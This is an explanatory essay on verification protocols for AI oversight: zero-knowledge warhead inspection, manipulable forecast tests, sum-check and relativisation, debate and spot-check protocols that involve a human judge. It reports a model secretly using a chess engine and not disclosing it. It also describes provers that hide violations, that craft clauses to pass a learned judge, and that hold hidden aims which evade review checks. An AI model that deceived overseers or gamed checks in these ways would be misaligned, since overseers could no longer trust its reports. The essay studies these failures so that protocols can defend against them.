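A weapons inspector may have to decide whether a sealed object is a real nuclear warhead when its owner will not let her see the design. An exact definition of the warhead would itself be secret, but the parties can agree to check a few properties that are harmless to reveal. Between 1996 and 2002, Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a system that would confirm only that an object contained plutonium, that the plutonium had at least a certain mass, and that its mix of isotopes was within limits. Such a test leaves a specification gap that an owner who wants to cheat has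 every reason to look for. Once the parties have agreed on the thresholds, the owner knows exactly which fakes would pass.

In 2012, Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, proposed comparing the object with a reference warhead that the inspector already trusts. The claim x becomes "this item matches the reference", and the relation holds if neutrons pass through both in the same pattern, within a set tolerance. Nobody has to define a warhead. In a later version, which Glaser and Goldston (2015) set out, one round goes like this:

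1. The owner secretly prepares two arrays of detectors. It loads each with the negative of the picture that neutrons would make after passing through the reference.
2. The inspector chooses at random which array goes behind the reference and which goes behind the test item.
3. A neutron source shines through each item, and the detectors add the new counts to those already loaded.
4. The inspector reads both arrays. If the items match, every detector shows the same total, apart from random variation.

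Suppose the agreed total is 5,000 and the reference lets 1,200 neutrons through to one detector. The owner loads 3,800 in advance, and a genuine item brings the count to about 5,000. A fake that contains less plutonium might let 1,500 through, for a total of 5,300. Random variation in a count of this size is about 71, the square root of 5,000, so the inspector would notice the difference. If the item is genuine, she sees only counts of about 5,000 across all the detectors, which reveal nothing about the 1,200.

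An owner with a fake could instead load one array with the negative of the fake. This works only if the inspector puts that array behind the fake, so the cheating goes undetected with probability 1/2 in one round and 1/32 over five. As in the three-colouring protocol, the prover has to prepare before it knows what the verifier will check. But here, unlike in Lean, secrecy is essential, because without it the owner would never agree to the inspection. The 2014 journal paper, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, stresses that the detectors never record the sensitive picture, so no electronic barrier has to hide it.

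The early evidence comes from computer simulations. Using a greatly simplified model of a warhead's core, Glaser and colleagues could detect the removal of 800 grams of plutonium and the replacement of the plutonium with lead. The inspector must still establish that the reference warhead is genuine, because if it were a dummy, every matching dummy would pass. She might take it from a deployed missile chosen at random, since a country is unlikely to arm its missiles with dummies.

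A trusted reference can replace a definition when the claim is that one thing is the same as another. This doesn't help with a new plan or diagnosis, because there is nothing trusted to compare it with.

### Forecasts

A forecast of a 30% chance of rain has no witness, because neither rain nor sunshine shows whether it was right. A tester can only examine a long record of forecasts. One natural test is calibration. It should have rained on about 30% of the days when the forecaster gave a 30% chance, and likewise for every other percentage.

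In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass this test in the long run, whatever the weather does. She has to randomize her forecasts, because an opponent who controlled the weather could make any fixed rule fail by sending rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and sun otherwise. If she instead chooses at random between two neighbouring forecasts, such as 49% and 51%, the opponent cannot tell in advance whether her forecast will be below 50%.

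Alvaro Sandroni proved in *The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts* (2003) that, under fairly general conditions, replacing the calibration test with another test does not solve the problem. Suppose a test gives its verdict after a fixed number of days, and an expert who knows the real probabilities passes it at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are. Then someone who knows nothing about these probabilities can also pass at least 95% of the time, for every possible sequence of weather, by choosing forecasts at random in a suitable way.

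The case of a single day is simple. If the true chance of rain is 50%, an expert will say so. A test that failed this forecast when it rained, or when it stayed dry, would fail her half the time, so the test has to pass it whether or not it rains. An ignorant forecaster can therefore always pass by saying 50%.

Over ten days this no longer works. There are 1,024 possible sequences of rain and sun, and a forecaster who says 50% every day treats them all as equally likely. The test can fail her if the actual weather matches any of as many as 51 chosen sequences, and still pass 95% of true experts who make the same forecasts.

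Sandroni's solution is to treat the test as a game. The forecaster chooses her forecasts, an opponent chooses the weather, and she wins if she passes. If the opponent had to reveal first the odds with which it would choose each sequence, she could simply use those odds as her forecasts. She would then be a true expert, and would pass at least 95% of the time. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, a player in such a game who may randomise loses nothing by having to choose first. So

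max over σ of min over s of Pr(σ passes on s) = min over P of max over f of Pr(f passes when the weather follows P) ≥ 0.95

Here σ is a randomised forecasting method, s is a sequence of weather, P is a set of odds for the sequences, and f is a fixed forecasting method. The left side describes a forecaster who knows nothing, and the right side describes one who hears the odds first. In proof-system terms, a test that is complete for every possible expert cannot be sound.

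In *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (2008), Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to tests with no fixed end date, as long as the verdict at any time depends only on the forecasts and the weather up to then. If there is no deadline, a tester can do better by demanding a complete theory in advance, including the forecasts the expert would make after weather that never occurs.

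The other ways around the theorem drop one of its remaining assumptions. One assumption is that the tester has no idea which probabilities are possible. Nabil Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues showed in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (2010) that a workable test exists if the tester knows that the process's long-run frequencies can be learned from data, as in most standard statistical models. The expert names a date by which she will have learned enough to predict those frequencies sharply, and the tester checks the prediction.

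The theorem also assumes a single forecaster. In *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008), Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed that a simple comparison can identify which of two forecasters is informed, unless their forecasts are nearly the same. Suppose one gives a 90% chance of rain every day and the other 50%, and it rains on 18 days out of 20. Each rainy day multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each dry day by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. After 20 days the odds are 1.8¹⁸ × 0.2², or nearly 1,600 to one. An overseer could compare two AI systems this way, but only if at least one of them knows something, and two systems with the same training data may well be ignorant of the same things.

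Finally, the ignorant forecaster may need enormous computation to find her random strategy. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (2009), Lance Fortnow and Vohra constructed a fast test that she could pass reliably only by solving problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. Like an argument system, such a test is sound against provers with limited computing power.

### Motives

Overseers would most like to check claims about an AI system's own motives, for example that it reported no security flaws because it found none, rather than because an unreported flaw might be useful to it later. A formal relation for this claim would have to define, in terms of the numbers inside the network, what counts as the system having found a flaw and what counts as it wanting something. It would have to define "because", presumably through what the system would have reported if it had found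 the same things but wanted something else. It would also have to specify a piece of data that establishes all this and that an overseer can check.

Nobody can yet write any of these parts. The SmartVault's designers could not say what it means for a network to know that a diamond is gone, even though people agree on what a missing diamond is. Motives are harder, because people disagree about what would count as a motive in a neural network, and about whether a system whose behavior changes with the wording of a prompt has stable motives at all.

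A small experiment shows how hard it is to infer a model's reasons from its conduct. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, had OpenAI's Astra model play chess against a strong program and told it that the game would measure its ability. In all 20 runs, Astra used a chess engine to choose its moves and never disclosed this in its final output. Hoang then added a definition of the model's own ability as its own reasoning. In five runs with this definition, Astra never used the engine, and lost. It may originally have taken "ability" to include its tools, or it may use any means of winning that nobody has clearly ruled out. Its failure to disclose the engine suggests the second explanation, but both fit all 25 runs.

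The overseer might instead ask for a claim about behaviour, such as that no prompt of up to 1,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) will make the model issue a certain command. The claim is exact, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ such prompts, and nobody knows how to produce a short proof that covers them all for a large model. Testing a sample would miss a system that misbehaves only on rare prompts.

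Evidence from inside the network may do better. Researchers can train a model to pursue a hidden aim, just as Mallen and colleagues planted errors in their models, and count how often a detector finds it. That gives an error rate for planted aims, but researchers would need another way to recognise aims that arise by accident in training to learn whether the rate also holds for them.

An overseer today can replace the motive with something she can observe. She could ask the same questions with and without a notice that a person will review the answers, and check whether the answers differ. The relation is exact, and a difference would be worth knowing about. But passing would not rule out a hidden aim, because a system that had one would also pass if it did not treat the notice as true.

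## Why a human judge is hard to fit into an interactive proof

Many oversight tasks fall between a Lean proof, which a computer can check, and a claim about motives, which nobody can define. Suppose an AI system drafts a contract of 1,000 clauses, and its overseer wants to know whether every clause is acceptable. He can define an acceptable clause well enough, as one the company's lawyer would accept on reading it, but he has no check that a computer can run. The lawyer can answer questions about clauses, but nobody, including her, can write down the rule she uses.

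### The judge as an oracle

Theorists model such a judge as an oracle, a function O that the parties can query but not inspect. Each query is the text of a clause, and the answer is 1 if the clause is acceptable and 0 if it is not. The rest of the check is an ordinary program C, which splits the contract into clauses, submits each one to the oracle, and outputs 1 if all the answers are 1. The claim to check is Cᴼ(x) = 1, where x is the contract and the superscript O means that C queries the oracle. Chiesa and colleagues treat a laboratory test the same way. A drug-design program submits a molecule and gets back a measurement, without access to the chemistry that produced it.

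The theory models the human judge as an oracle and counts each question to her as a single step of computation. In practice, one answer from a judge such as a lawyer may cost more than running the rest of the program, so a useful protocol has to ask her very few questions. The theory also lets the prover question the oracle freely, but a real AI system would have to predict most of the lawyer's answers, since otherwise the protocol would save her no time.

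The overseer still has to write the program C, which may be hard. A program that checks each clause separately misses contradictions between clauses, and checking every pair as well would add 499,500 questions. *How to Avoid Debate* leaves open what to do when the overseer cannot describe the computation at all.

If the AI system claims that the contract contains an unacceptable clause, it can name clause 613 as a witness, and one question to the lawyer is enough to check the claim. But the company wants assurance that the contract contains no unacceptable clause, and no single clause can show that.

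### What one untrusted prover can prove

For claims that involve no oracle, interaction overcomes this problem. Around 1990, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found an interactive proof for claims such as "no choice of true and false satisfies this formula", for which nobody knows a short witness that always works. Adi Shamir then extended their method to all of PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory but unlimited time. His theorem is called IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs with a single prover.

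An example is the claim that the player to move can force a win in the board game Hex on a large board. A complete winning strategy must include a reply to every line of play, so it may be far too long to send. The theorem shows that an untrusted prover can still convince a weak verifier in a manageable number of messages.

The method behind the theorem is the sum-check protocol, which MIT's *SumCheck* (2026), a set of lecture notes, sets out in general form. It starts by turning logic into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the formula "x₁ or x₂" becomes

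f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂

This equals 1 if at least one variable is 1, and 0 if both are 0. Adding up f over the four combinations gives 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, the number of combinations that make the formula true. If no combination satisfies a formula, the sum is 0. A protocol for checking sums can therefore also prove that no satisfying combination exists.

Unlike the logical formula, f also accepts numbers other than 0 and 1. The prover and verifier work modulo 97 and let x₁ and x₂ be any number from 0 to 96. A value such as 5 has no meaning as true or false, but it helps the verifier to catch cheats. The protocol goes like this:

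1. The prover claims that the sum is 3.
2. The prover sends the polynomial g₁(x₁) = x₁ + 1, which should equal f(x₁, 0) + f(x₁, 1). The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 1 + 2 = 3.
3. The verifier picks a random number, here 5, and computes g₁(5) = 6. The prover now has to show that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 6.
4. The prover sends g₂(x₂) = 5 − 4x₂, which should equal f(5, x₂). The verifier checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = 5 + 1 = 6.
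5. The verifier picks another random number, here 11, and computes g₂(11) = 5 − 44 = −39, which is 58 modulo 97. It then puts 5 and 11 into the formula itself. This gives 5 + 11 − 55 = −39, which is again 58, so it accepts.

Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 4. The values of the true line, x₁ + 1, at 0 and 1 add up to 3, so the prover has to send a different line. It must also be straight, because the verifier rejects anything more complicated. If the prover sends 2x₁ + 1, the values are 1 and 3, and the check passes. But two different straight lines meet in at most one point, and these two meet only at 0. When the verifier picks 5, the prover's line gives 11 and the true line gives 6, so the prover has to defend another false claim. It can send 5 + x₂, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11, and pass again. But when the verifier picks 11 for x₂, this line gives 16, while the verifier's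 own evaluation of the formula gives 58.

The prover escapes only if one of the random numbers falls where a false line meets the true one, which happens with probability at most 2/97. In general, MIT gives the bound

chance of cheating ≤ m·d / |F|

where m is the number of variables, d is the highest power to which any variable appears, and |F| is the number of values to choose from. A sum over 100 variables has about 10³⁰ terms, but the protocol takes only 100 rounds. If no variable appears to a higher power than 3 and the modulus is 128 bits long, a cheat succeeds with probability of about 10⁻³⁶.

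### Questions that a judge cannot answer

The protocol depends on the last step. The cheating prover passed both earlier checks, and the verifier caught it only by computing f(5, 11) itself.

Suppose one clause of the contract covers damage to rented equipment. Let x₁ be 1 if the clause caps the tenant's liability, and x₂ be 1 if it requires insurance. The lawyer accepts the clause if it does at least one of these. Her verdicts match the formula above, but nobody has written her rule down, so the overseer can only ask her for verdicts. She can judge each of the four versions of the clause, but she can't judge x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 11, because those values don't describe a clause. The prover and verifier can therefore follow the protocol only until step 5, where it fails.

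The overseer could try to compute the missing value from verdicts she can give. As Georgetown University's *Lecture 3* explains, for any set of yes-or-no answers there is exactly one polynomial that fits them all and contains no variable to a higher power than 1. If a₀₀, a₀₁, a₁₀ and a₁₁ are her verdicts on the four versions, its value at (5, 11) is

40·a₀₀ − 44·a₀₁ − 50·a₁₀ + 55·a₁₁

Her verdicts are 0, 1, 1 and 1, which give −39, or 58 again. But the overseer needs all four verdicts to get this result. With 30 yes-or-no features instead of two, a clause has more than a billion versions, and he would need her verdict on practically all of them for a single check. He would not need her verdicts if he had a written formula, because he could put 5 and 11 straight into it.

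The lawyer cannot solve the problem by making up numbers either, because they would all have to lie on the same polynomial as her real verdicts, and she has no way to ensure that. With a database, by contrast, whoever holds all the entries can compute the extra values. Guan and colleagues note that IP = PSPACE still holds with an oracle if the parties can also query an extended version of the oracle that includes such values.

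### Results that survive any oracle

A result relativises if it still holds when all parties can consult the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. Sum-check fails in this setting, and no cleverer protocol could make IP = PSPACE relativise. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992) proved this in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, showing that the theorem fails with probability 1 if coin tosses determine the oracle's answers.

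The proof uses the claim that an oracle answers yes to an odd number of questions of a given length. A computer with little memory can check this by going through all the questions and tracking whether the number of yes answers so far is odd or even. There are about a trillion 40-bit questions. Changing the answer to one of them, chosen at random, reverses whether the claim is true, but a verifier that asks a million questions has only about a one in a million chance of finding the change. The prover doesn't help, because it can behave exactly as if nothing had changed.

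The overseer with a contract could ask the lawyer about all 1,000 clauses but would like to ask about fewer. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, showed that no protocol can guarantee such a saving for every computation. (ROM stands for the random oracle model, in which the oracle gives random answers, and a succinct argument is one that takes much less work to check than the computation itself.) For any length t, they found computations that a verifier can check only by asking a number of questions proportional to t. This holds even if the two parties exchange many messages, the verifier does a great deal of other computation, and the protocol has to withstand only provers with limited computing power.

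Suppose a protocol for checking the contract accepts a good one at least 99% of the time and a bad one at most 1% of the time. Suppose also that the lawyer would accept one contract in full and object only to clause 613 in another. For the second contract, a cheating prover can run the honest prover's program and falsely answer "acceptable" whenever the program queries her judgment of clause 613. The verifier then receives exactly the messages it would have received for the good contract, so it can distinguish the two only by asking the lawyer about clause 613.

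The verifier has to accept in one case and reject in the other, so it must ask about that clause at least 98% of the time. The same holds for every other clause, so on average it must ask about at least 980 of the 1,000. *How to Avoid Debate* calls the output of such a computation unstable, because it depends on every answer being right. Limiting the prover's computing power does not help, because cheating takes hardly more work than proving honestly.

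(The full proof is harder because the oracle is random, and a judge who tossed a coin for each clause would almost never accept all 1,000. Barbara and colleagues therefore use a computation in which changing one answer reverses the output for a large share of all oracles.)

A second theorem in the same paper shows that when a claim has a long witness, the prover's messages cannot in general be much shorter than the witness, even if the verifier may ask many more questions than the original computation did. The messages have to direct the verifier to the right questions, and short messages can point to relatively few places. Suppose the witness is 100 bits long and the messages total 20 bits, which allows about a million possible messages. If each leads to 1,000 questions, then for any given coin tosses the verifier can reach at most about a billion questions, while there are about 10³⁰ possible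 witnesses.

These theorems rule out a protocol that works for every computation and every oracle, but not protocols for narrower cases. Debate adds an opponent who can point out clause 613. Other protocols assume that a few wrong answers cannot change the output, or let the verifier return the prover to an earlier state.

### Is a person like an arbitrary oracle?

In 2025, the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, argued as a rule of thumb that an interactive proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The verifiers in this setting are people, whom we can question but cannot write out as a circuit or evaluate at numbers such as 5 and 11.

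The team concedes that it has no exact definition of a non-relativising result, and that somebody may find a use for one. It would welcome that, because non-relativising techniques are often stronger. The rule applies only when the judgement comes from people or something equally messy, so it is no objection to having the Lean kernel check a proof. A result that relativises may still be useless for oversight. An oracle that both parties can question represents human intuition and its limits, but it leaves out what the AI system has learned and cannot explain, like an experienced doctor's sense of how much each symptom counts.

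The most obvious objection to the rule is that people do not answer at random. A lawyer who rejects one unlimited indemnity will probably reject the next. If her verdicts followed a few simple patterns, the overseer could learn them from a modest number of questions and predict her other verdicts. *How to Avoid Debate* suggests studying "learnable" oracles of this kind in future work.

Knowing the lawyer's regular habits could help the overseer a great deal with ordinary contracts. But soundness has to hold for whatever contract the prover chooses to write. If the overseer's picture of the lawyer is right for 99% of clauses, a dishonest prover can look for clauses among the other 1%. Her habits are enough only if the overseer knows they have no exceptions, or if the exceptions can do little harm.

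Arguments from oracles also warrant caution because an earlier one failed. Charles Bennett and John Gill had proposed that any relation between complexity classes that holds for almost all oracles also holds without them. As Chang and colleagues recount, an oracle result had led researchers to believe that interactive proofs could not handle every claim that no witness exists. Sum-check showed that they can. The oracle result did not carry over because an ordinary formula can be inspected and evaluated at numbers like 5 and 11, while an oracle cannot.

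This history weakens the rule less than it might seem to. The researchers went wrong by treating something they could inspect as a black box, but a human judge really is a black box at present, because we don't know how she reaches her judgments. Since a brain is a physical system, perhaps a vast circuit could reproduce its answers, but nobody has that circuit.

Chang and colleagues also found that the result depends on how the theory defines success. If the verifier need only accept true claims with probability above one half and false claims with probability below one half, interactive proofs cover PSPACE whatever the oracle is. But this definition allows the two probabilities to be so close that no practical number of repetitions would be enough to distinguish them.

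In some respects, it is harder to design a protocol for a person than for an oracle. An oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, but a lawyer may accept a clause in the morning and reject it later when she is tired. A clever system may also be able to sway her by how it words the question. A protocol that works with every oracle could therefore fail with a human judge.

### Replacing the judge with a model

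One option would be to train a neural network to predict the lawyer's verdicts and use it in her place. A neural network is a long series of simple operations on known numbers, so anyone who has the weights can write it out as a circuit. The claim becomes "this network accepts all 1,000 clauses", which involves no oracle, so the classical protocols apply.

Interactive proofs can be very efficient. MIT describes the GKR protocol, built from sum-check, for circuits with a sufficiently regular layout. If the circuit has S gates and its longest chain of gates has length D, the verifier's work grows in proportion to the length of the input plus D times a power of log S. The prover's work is at most a fixed power of S, so the prover does not need unlimited computing power. Chiesa and colleagues cite zero-knowledge proofs for the outputs of networks as large as language models.

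But the proof is now about the network's verdict, which may differ from the lawyer's. If the AI system has a copy of the network, it can privately try thousands of wordings of a harmful clause until one passes. It cannot test wordings on the lawyer in the same way, though it can try to predict her verdict. A protocol with perfect soundness would still accept the contract, since the network did accept every clause. This is the same specification gap as when the program met the hospital manager's specification with an empty patient list.

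Replacing the lawyer with a network also removes much of the reason for having a protocol. The lawyer's time was the expensive part, but running a network on 1,000 clauses takes little compute, so the overseer can do it himself. A proof becomes worthwhile when the computation consults the network many millions of times, or when the overseer isn't allowed to see the contract or the network's weights. In an experiment by Guan and colleagues, the judge was a small classifier that guesses a handwritten digit from six of its pixels, and the largest computation consulted it about 67 million times. They treated the classifier as a black box, although they could have written it out. The experiment measures the resources needed to run their protocol, but it cannot show whether a lawyer's verdicts would suit the protocol as well as a classifier's do.

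The lawyer also has to judge some clauses herself to measure how closely the network matches her. If she and the network agree on all 300 clauses drawn at random from ordinary contracts, they probably disagree on fewer than 1% of such clauses. That figure does not apply to clauses that an AI system has written to get past the network, and she would have to read the contract to find those.

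## Protocols for computations that consult a human judge

Sum-check failed because the lawyer could not judge a clause with x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 11. A protocol that consults her can ask her only about real clauses, so it needs something other than the algebra to catch false claims. One option is a second AI system that looks for mistakes in the first one's claims. Other protocols use a single prover, but they work only if a few wrong answers from the judge could not change the result.

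### Debate

In a debate, the second AI system acts as an opponent. Suppose the overseer's program takes about a million steps to check the contract, and some of these steps are questions to the lawyer. The prover claims that the program accepts the contract, and the opponent denies it. The debate can then go like this:

1. The prover states what the program's memory contains halfway through the run.
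2. The opponent says whether the mistake lies before or after that point.
3. They do the same with the half that the opponent chose, then with a quarter of the run, and so on.
4. After 20 rounds, only one step is left. The overseer checks it himself or, if the step is a question about a clause, puts the question to the lawyer.

The lawyer therefore answers at most one question. Because each round halves the disputed part, even a computation of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps takes only 1,000 rounds, as long as its memory is small enough to write out in a message. This is why debate can cover all of PSPACE, as Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei showed in 2018. Their result relativises because the lawyer only ever judges a real clause.

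*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process in software development. One AI system writes a large change to a program, and another objects that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function step by step. The second disputes one step, a call to a software library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the version in use differs from the documented one. The human judge then only has to look up which version is in use and doesn't need to understand the whole change.

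To get this efficiency, the overseer has to rely on the opponent. According to *How to Avoid Debate*, he must assume that the two systems are equally able, that each has a reason to argue against the other, and that one of them is truthful. But he needs oversight most when he doesn't know whether he can trust any AI system. Two copies of the same model might share a mistaken belief, or both prefer the same false answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei based their hope on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which may be true only of some subjects.

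Even an honest opponent of equal ability can lose. Beth Barnes described the reason, known as the obfuscated arguments problem, in 2020. Suppose the prover claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both systems know from a fast test that the number has factors, but the test doesn't find them. The prover divides the range of possible smaller factors into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false but not which one. If it guesses, it has one chance in ten of choosing the right interval, and the prover then divides the chosen interval into ten more. After about 300 rounds, the chance that every guess was right is around 10⁻³⁰⁰.

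In this example, the opponent could run the fast test in front of the judge instead. Other subjects may have no such test, leaving only a strong suspicion that a long argument contains an error. Barnes also saw arguments like this arise in experiments without anyone planning them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a remedy in June 2025. The opponent estimates how likely each of the prover's subclaims is to be true, instead of having to find the flaw. The prover then has to pick an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. The opponent can give each of the ten intervals a 10% chance of containing the factor. Unless the prover knows where the factor is, it cannot reliably find an estimate that is far off, so it gains almost nothing from the confusion it created. The opponent needs more computation than the prover, and the bound on how much more includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q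 is the number of subclaims in a round. This is already about a billion for ten subclaims, so q has to be small.

This protocol also rejects some correct arguments. If the number really were prime, the argument from intervals would be valid, but without the fast test neither the opponent nor the judge could distinguish it from the false version. An honest prover can count on winning only with a stable argument, which tolerates small errors in its subclaims. In the formal definition, an argument is ρ-stable if errors that affect each subclaim with probability at most ε overturn the conclusion with probability at most ρ·ε. (The definition in the 2025 preprint was different and made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found the mistake and corrected it.)

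*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the opponent's task further. Suppose a claim is true if most of the 99 papers on a subject support it, and the prover says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 support it, so the prover has lied about at least 17 of the 66. An opponent who picks one of the 66 at random has at least about a 26% chance of finding a lie. If the prover instead says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single lie could be enough to make a false claim look true, and a random pick would find that lie only 2% of the time. The opponent can then win by objecting that the argument is too sensitive.

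It may take a further argument to settle whether a paper supports the claim. If the opponent has a one-in-four chance of following a lie through each level of argument, it follows the lie through three levels with probability 1/64, so the overseer has to run the debate many times. In general, if the chance at each level is at least 1/ρ, the chance over d levels is at least 1/ρᵈ. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol that learns about the judge only by asking her questions can do much better. Their protocol is also more reliable than the 2025 one, which guarantees good results only on average over many questions. In their protocol, an honest prover with a stable argument always wins, and enough repetitions catch a false answer to any individual question.

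The opponent in this protocol needs no insight into the subject. It uses the structure of the argument to calculate how often to pick each subclaim, then picks at random. A trusted program could therefore replace the second AI system, at least when the rule for combining subclaims is as simple as a majority vote, and the protocol would become a spot check of the first.

### Spot checks of a single prover

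*How to Avoid Debate* removes the opponent altogether. It calls a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the judge's answers are wrong. The simplest of its protocols for robust computations works like this:

1. The prover runs the program and records every question to the judge along with the answer. It commits to the whole record with a hash tree, which produces one short string and lets the prover open any single entry later.
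2. The prover proves that the program accepts if the judge's answers are the ones in the record. These answers are now ordinary data, so this claim involves no oracle, and existing proof systems can handle it.
3. The overseer picks some entries at random. The prover opens them, and the overseer puts the same questions to the judge. He rejects the claim if any of her answers differs from the record.

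Suppose the program should have rejected but the prover has a record that makes it accept. Because the computation is robust, changing at most a fraction ε of the answers would not have changed the output. More than a fraction ε of the answers in that record must therefore be false, so a false one is easy to find by sampling.

If a computation uses 10,000 judgements and its result changes only if more than 5% of them are wrong, the prover has to falsify more than 500 answers to prove a false result. Each random check misses the false answers with probability below 0.95, so 90 checks all miss them with probability below 0.95⁹⁰, or just under 1%. With ten million judgements and the same 5% margin, 90 checks would give the same bound.

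Now suppose that a single judgement decides the result. If the prover falsifies that answer, the same 90 checks find it with probability 90/10,000, or 0.9%. To find it 99% of the time, the overseer would have to check 9,900 of the 10,000 answers, even though this computation can have the same length and the same judge as the one that needed only 90 checks.

An honest prover can easily fail if one disagreement is enough to reject. An AI system that predicts the judge correctly 98% of the time has the right result, because 2% is within the 5% margin, but it would pass 90 checks only about 16% of the time. The overseer could allow a few disagreements, but would then need about 800 checks to keep the chances of rejecting a record with 2% of its answers wrong and of accepting one with 5% wrong both near 1%. The theorems avoid this problem by assuming that the prover can question the judge as often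 as it likes.

### Stopping the prover from changing its record

The hash tree protects the record only against provers with limited computing power. *How to Avoid Debate* also has protocols that don't limit the prover's computing power, in which the prover never commits to the record cryptographically. A difficulty arises in these protocols when later questions depend on earlier answers. For example, the program might ask whether a clause covers damage and, only if it does, whether the clause requires insurance. To check that a later question was the right one to ask, the overseer needs the earlier answers. A cheating prover could give slightly different versions of those answers to justify different later questions.

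The remedy is for the prover to start by sending a checksum, which is a short summary of the answers. A simple one adds up the positions of all the "yes" answers. If the judge would say yes to questions 2, 5 and 9, the checksum is 16. Changing answer 5 to "no" makes it 11, and changing answer 7 to "yes" makes it 23. Any two different records that each contain at most one false answer have different checksums, so at most one such record fits the checksum the prover sent, and the prover has to stick to that record. The actual protocol uses checksums from the theory of error-correcting codes, which do the same for records with many false answers.

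The table shows the different trade-offs in the paper's four theorems, leaving out slowly growing factors. In it, ε is the fraction of wrong answers the computation tolerates, and depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step depends on the one before.

| Type of computation | Questions to the judge | Overseer's own computation | Rounds of messages | Sound against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
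| Robust, with all questions fixed in advance | About 1/ε | Grows with ε × number of judgements × depth, plus 1/ε and the length of the input | About the depth | Any prover |
| Robust, with questions in d levels that depend on earlier answers | About d/ε | d times as much | d times as many | Any prover |
| Robust, with questions in any order and a hash tree | About 1/ε | Grows with 1/ε plus the length of the input | A small fixed number | Provers with limited computing power |
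| Not necessarily robust, but the judge is a low-degree polynomial | 1 | Grows with the length of the input | Grows with the logarithm of the input's length | Provers with limited computing power |

An overseer who depends on the lawyer can use only the first three rows. The last row looks best, but it requires a judge that can answer at points such as x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 11. The lawyer can't do this, though a database can.

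### Which tasks are robust

*How to Avoid Debate* argues that robustness is a natural requirement because people make mistakes, so a result that one wrong answer can overturn is not very meaningful. Yet the paper's opening example is a legal contract in which every passage has to be correct, so one wrong answer can overturn the result. If one clause in 1,000 is bad, 90 random checks have a 9% chance of finding it.

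The paper suggests that redundancy could make a task robust, for instance by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This would protect the company against a lawyer's mistakes, but not against a lying prover. With three lawyers per clause, the prover needs to falsify only two of the 3,000 judgements, both about clause 613, to get the contract through. Two in 3,000 is a smaller share than one in 1,000, so random checks are even less likely to find the lie.

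The overseer could settle for a weaker claim, such as that the lawyer would accept at least 95% of the clauses. If she would accept only 90%, the prover has to lie about at least 50 clauses, and spot checks work well. But a single clause that commits the company to unlimited damages could make the contract unacceptable, even if the lawyer would accept the other 999.

The example of Guan and colleagues, in which a model reads a company's records and reports which laws it has broken, has the same weakness. The model may be able to support a claim that the company broke a law by pointing to the page that shows it. But a single page could disprove a claim that the company broke no laws, and a dishonest prover could hide the violation by misreporting only that page.

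Pooling many judgements gives robust results when the outcome is not close, for example when testing whether readers generally prefer one chatbot's answers to another's. But the overseer may not need a prover in such cases. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that when a program only counts votes, the overseer can estimate the outcome by asking the judge directly, using about as many questions as the protocol would require.

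The protocol becomes useful when the program does more than count the judge's answers, or uses them to decide what to ask next. One example might be a tournament in which the program asks a judge to compare pairs of essays, uses the results to choose the next pairs, and finally reports which of two AI models writes better essays. The overseer can't sample the later comparisons without first finding out which pairs the program would choose. If one model is clearly better, a few wrong comparisons should not change the result, although someone would have to show that early mistakes don't compound.

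For checking the contract, a capable opponent is more promising than spot checks. If it recognises what is wrong with clause 613, it can name the clause, and the lawyer has to read only that one. Li and colleagues' lower bound does not rule this out, because it treats the lawyer as a black box. The bound counts the opponent's questions as well as the judge's, but an opponent that has learned how the lawyer thinks may need to ask very few. The overseer then once again has to trust the opponent to report the problems it finds.

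### Rewinding the model

An overseer who runs the AI model on his own machines doesn't need a hash tree to keep it from changing its answers. Guan and colleagues propose that he save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question. The model then answers the second question with no memory of the first. The extractor for Schnorr's protocol also rewinds the prover, but to recover a secret.

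The three-colouring protocol shows why rewinding can replace a commitment. The overseer saves the model's state at the start of a round instead of collecting locked boxes. He picks an edge, asks for the colour of the vertex at one end, then restores the saved state and asks for the colour at the other end. Suppose the graph is the hub and ring, which has no three-colouring. A cheating model must name a colour different from its first answer to pass, but the restored state contains no trace of that answer.

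The saved state, which has to include any random numbers the model will use, commits the model to one answer for each vertex the overseer might ask about. These answers form a colouring of the whole graph, even though the model never wrote one down, so the overseer picks a bad edge with probability at least 1/10, just as he would with locked boxes.

This version hides nothing from the overseer, who could restore the state once for each vertex and collect an honest prover's entire colouring. Debate and spot checks do not rely on hiding the evidence either. In all these protocols, the lawyer and the overseer may read any part of the contract, and the aim is to save them from reading all of it.

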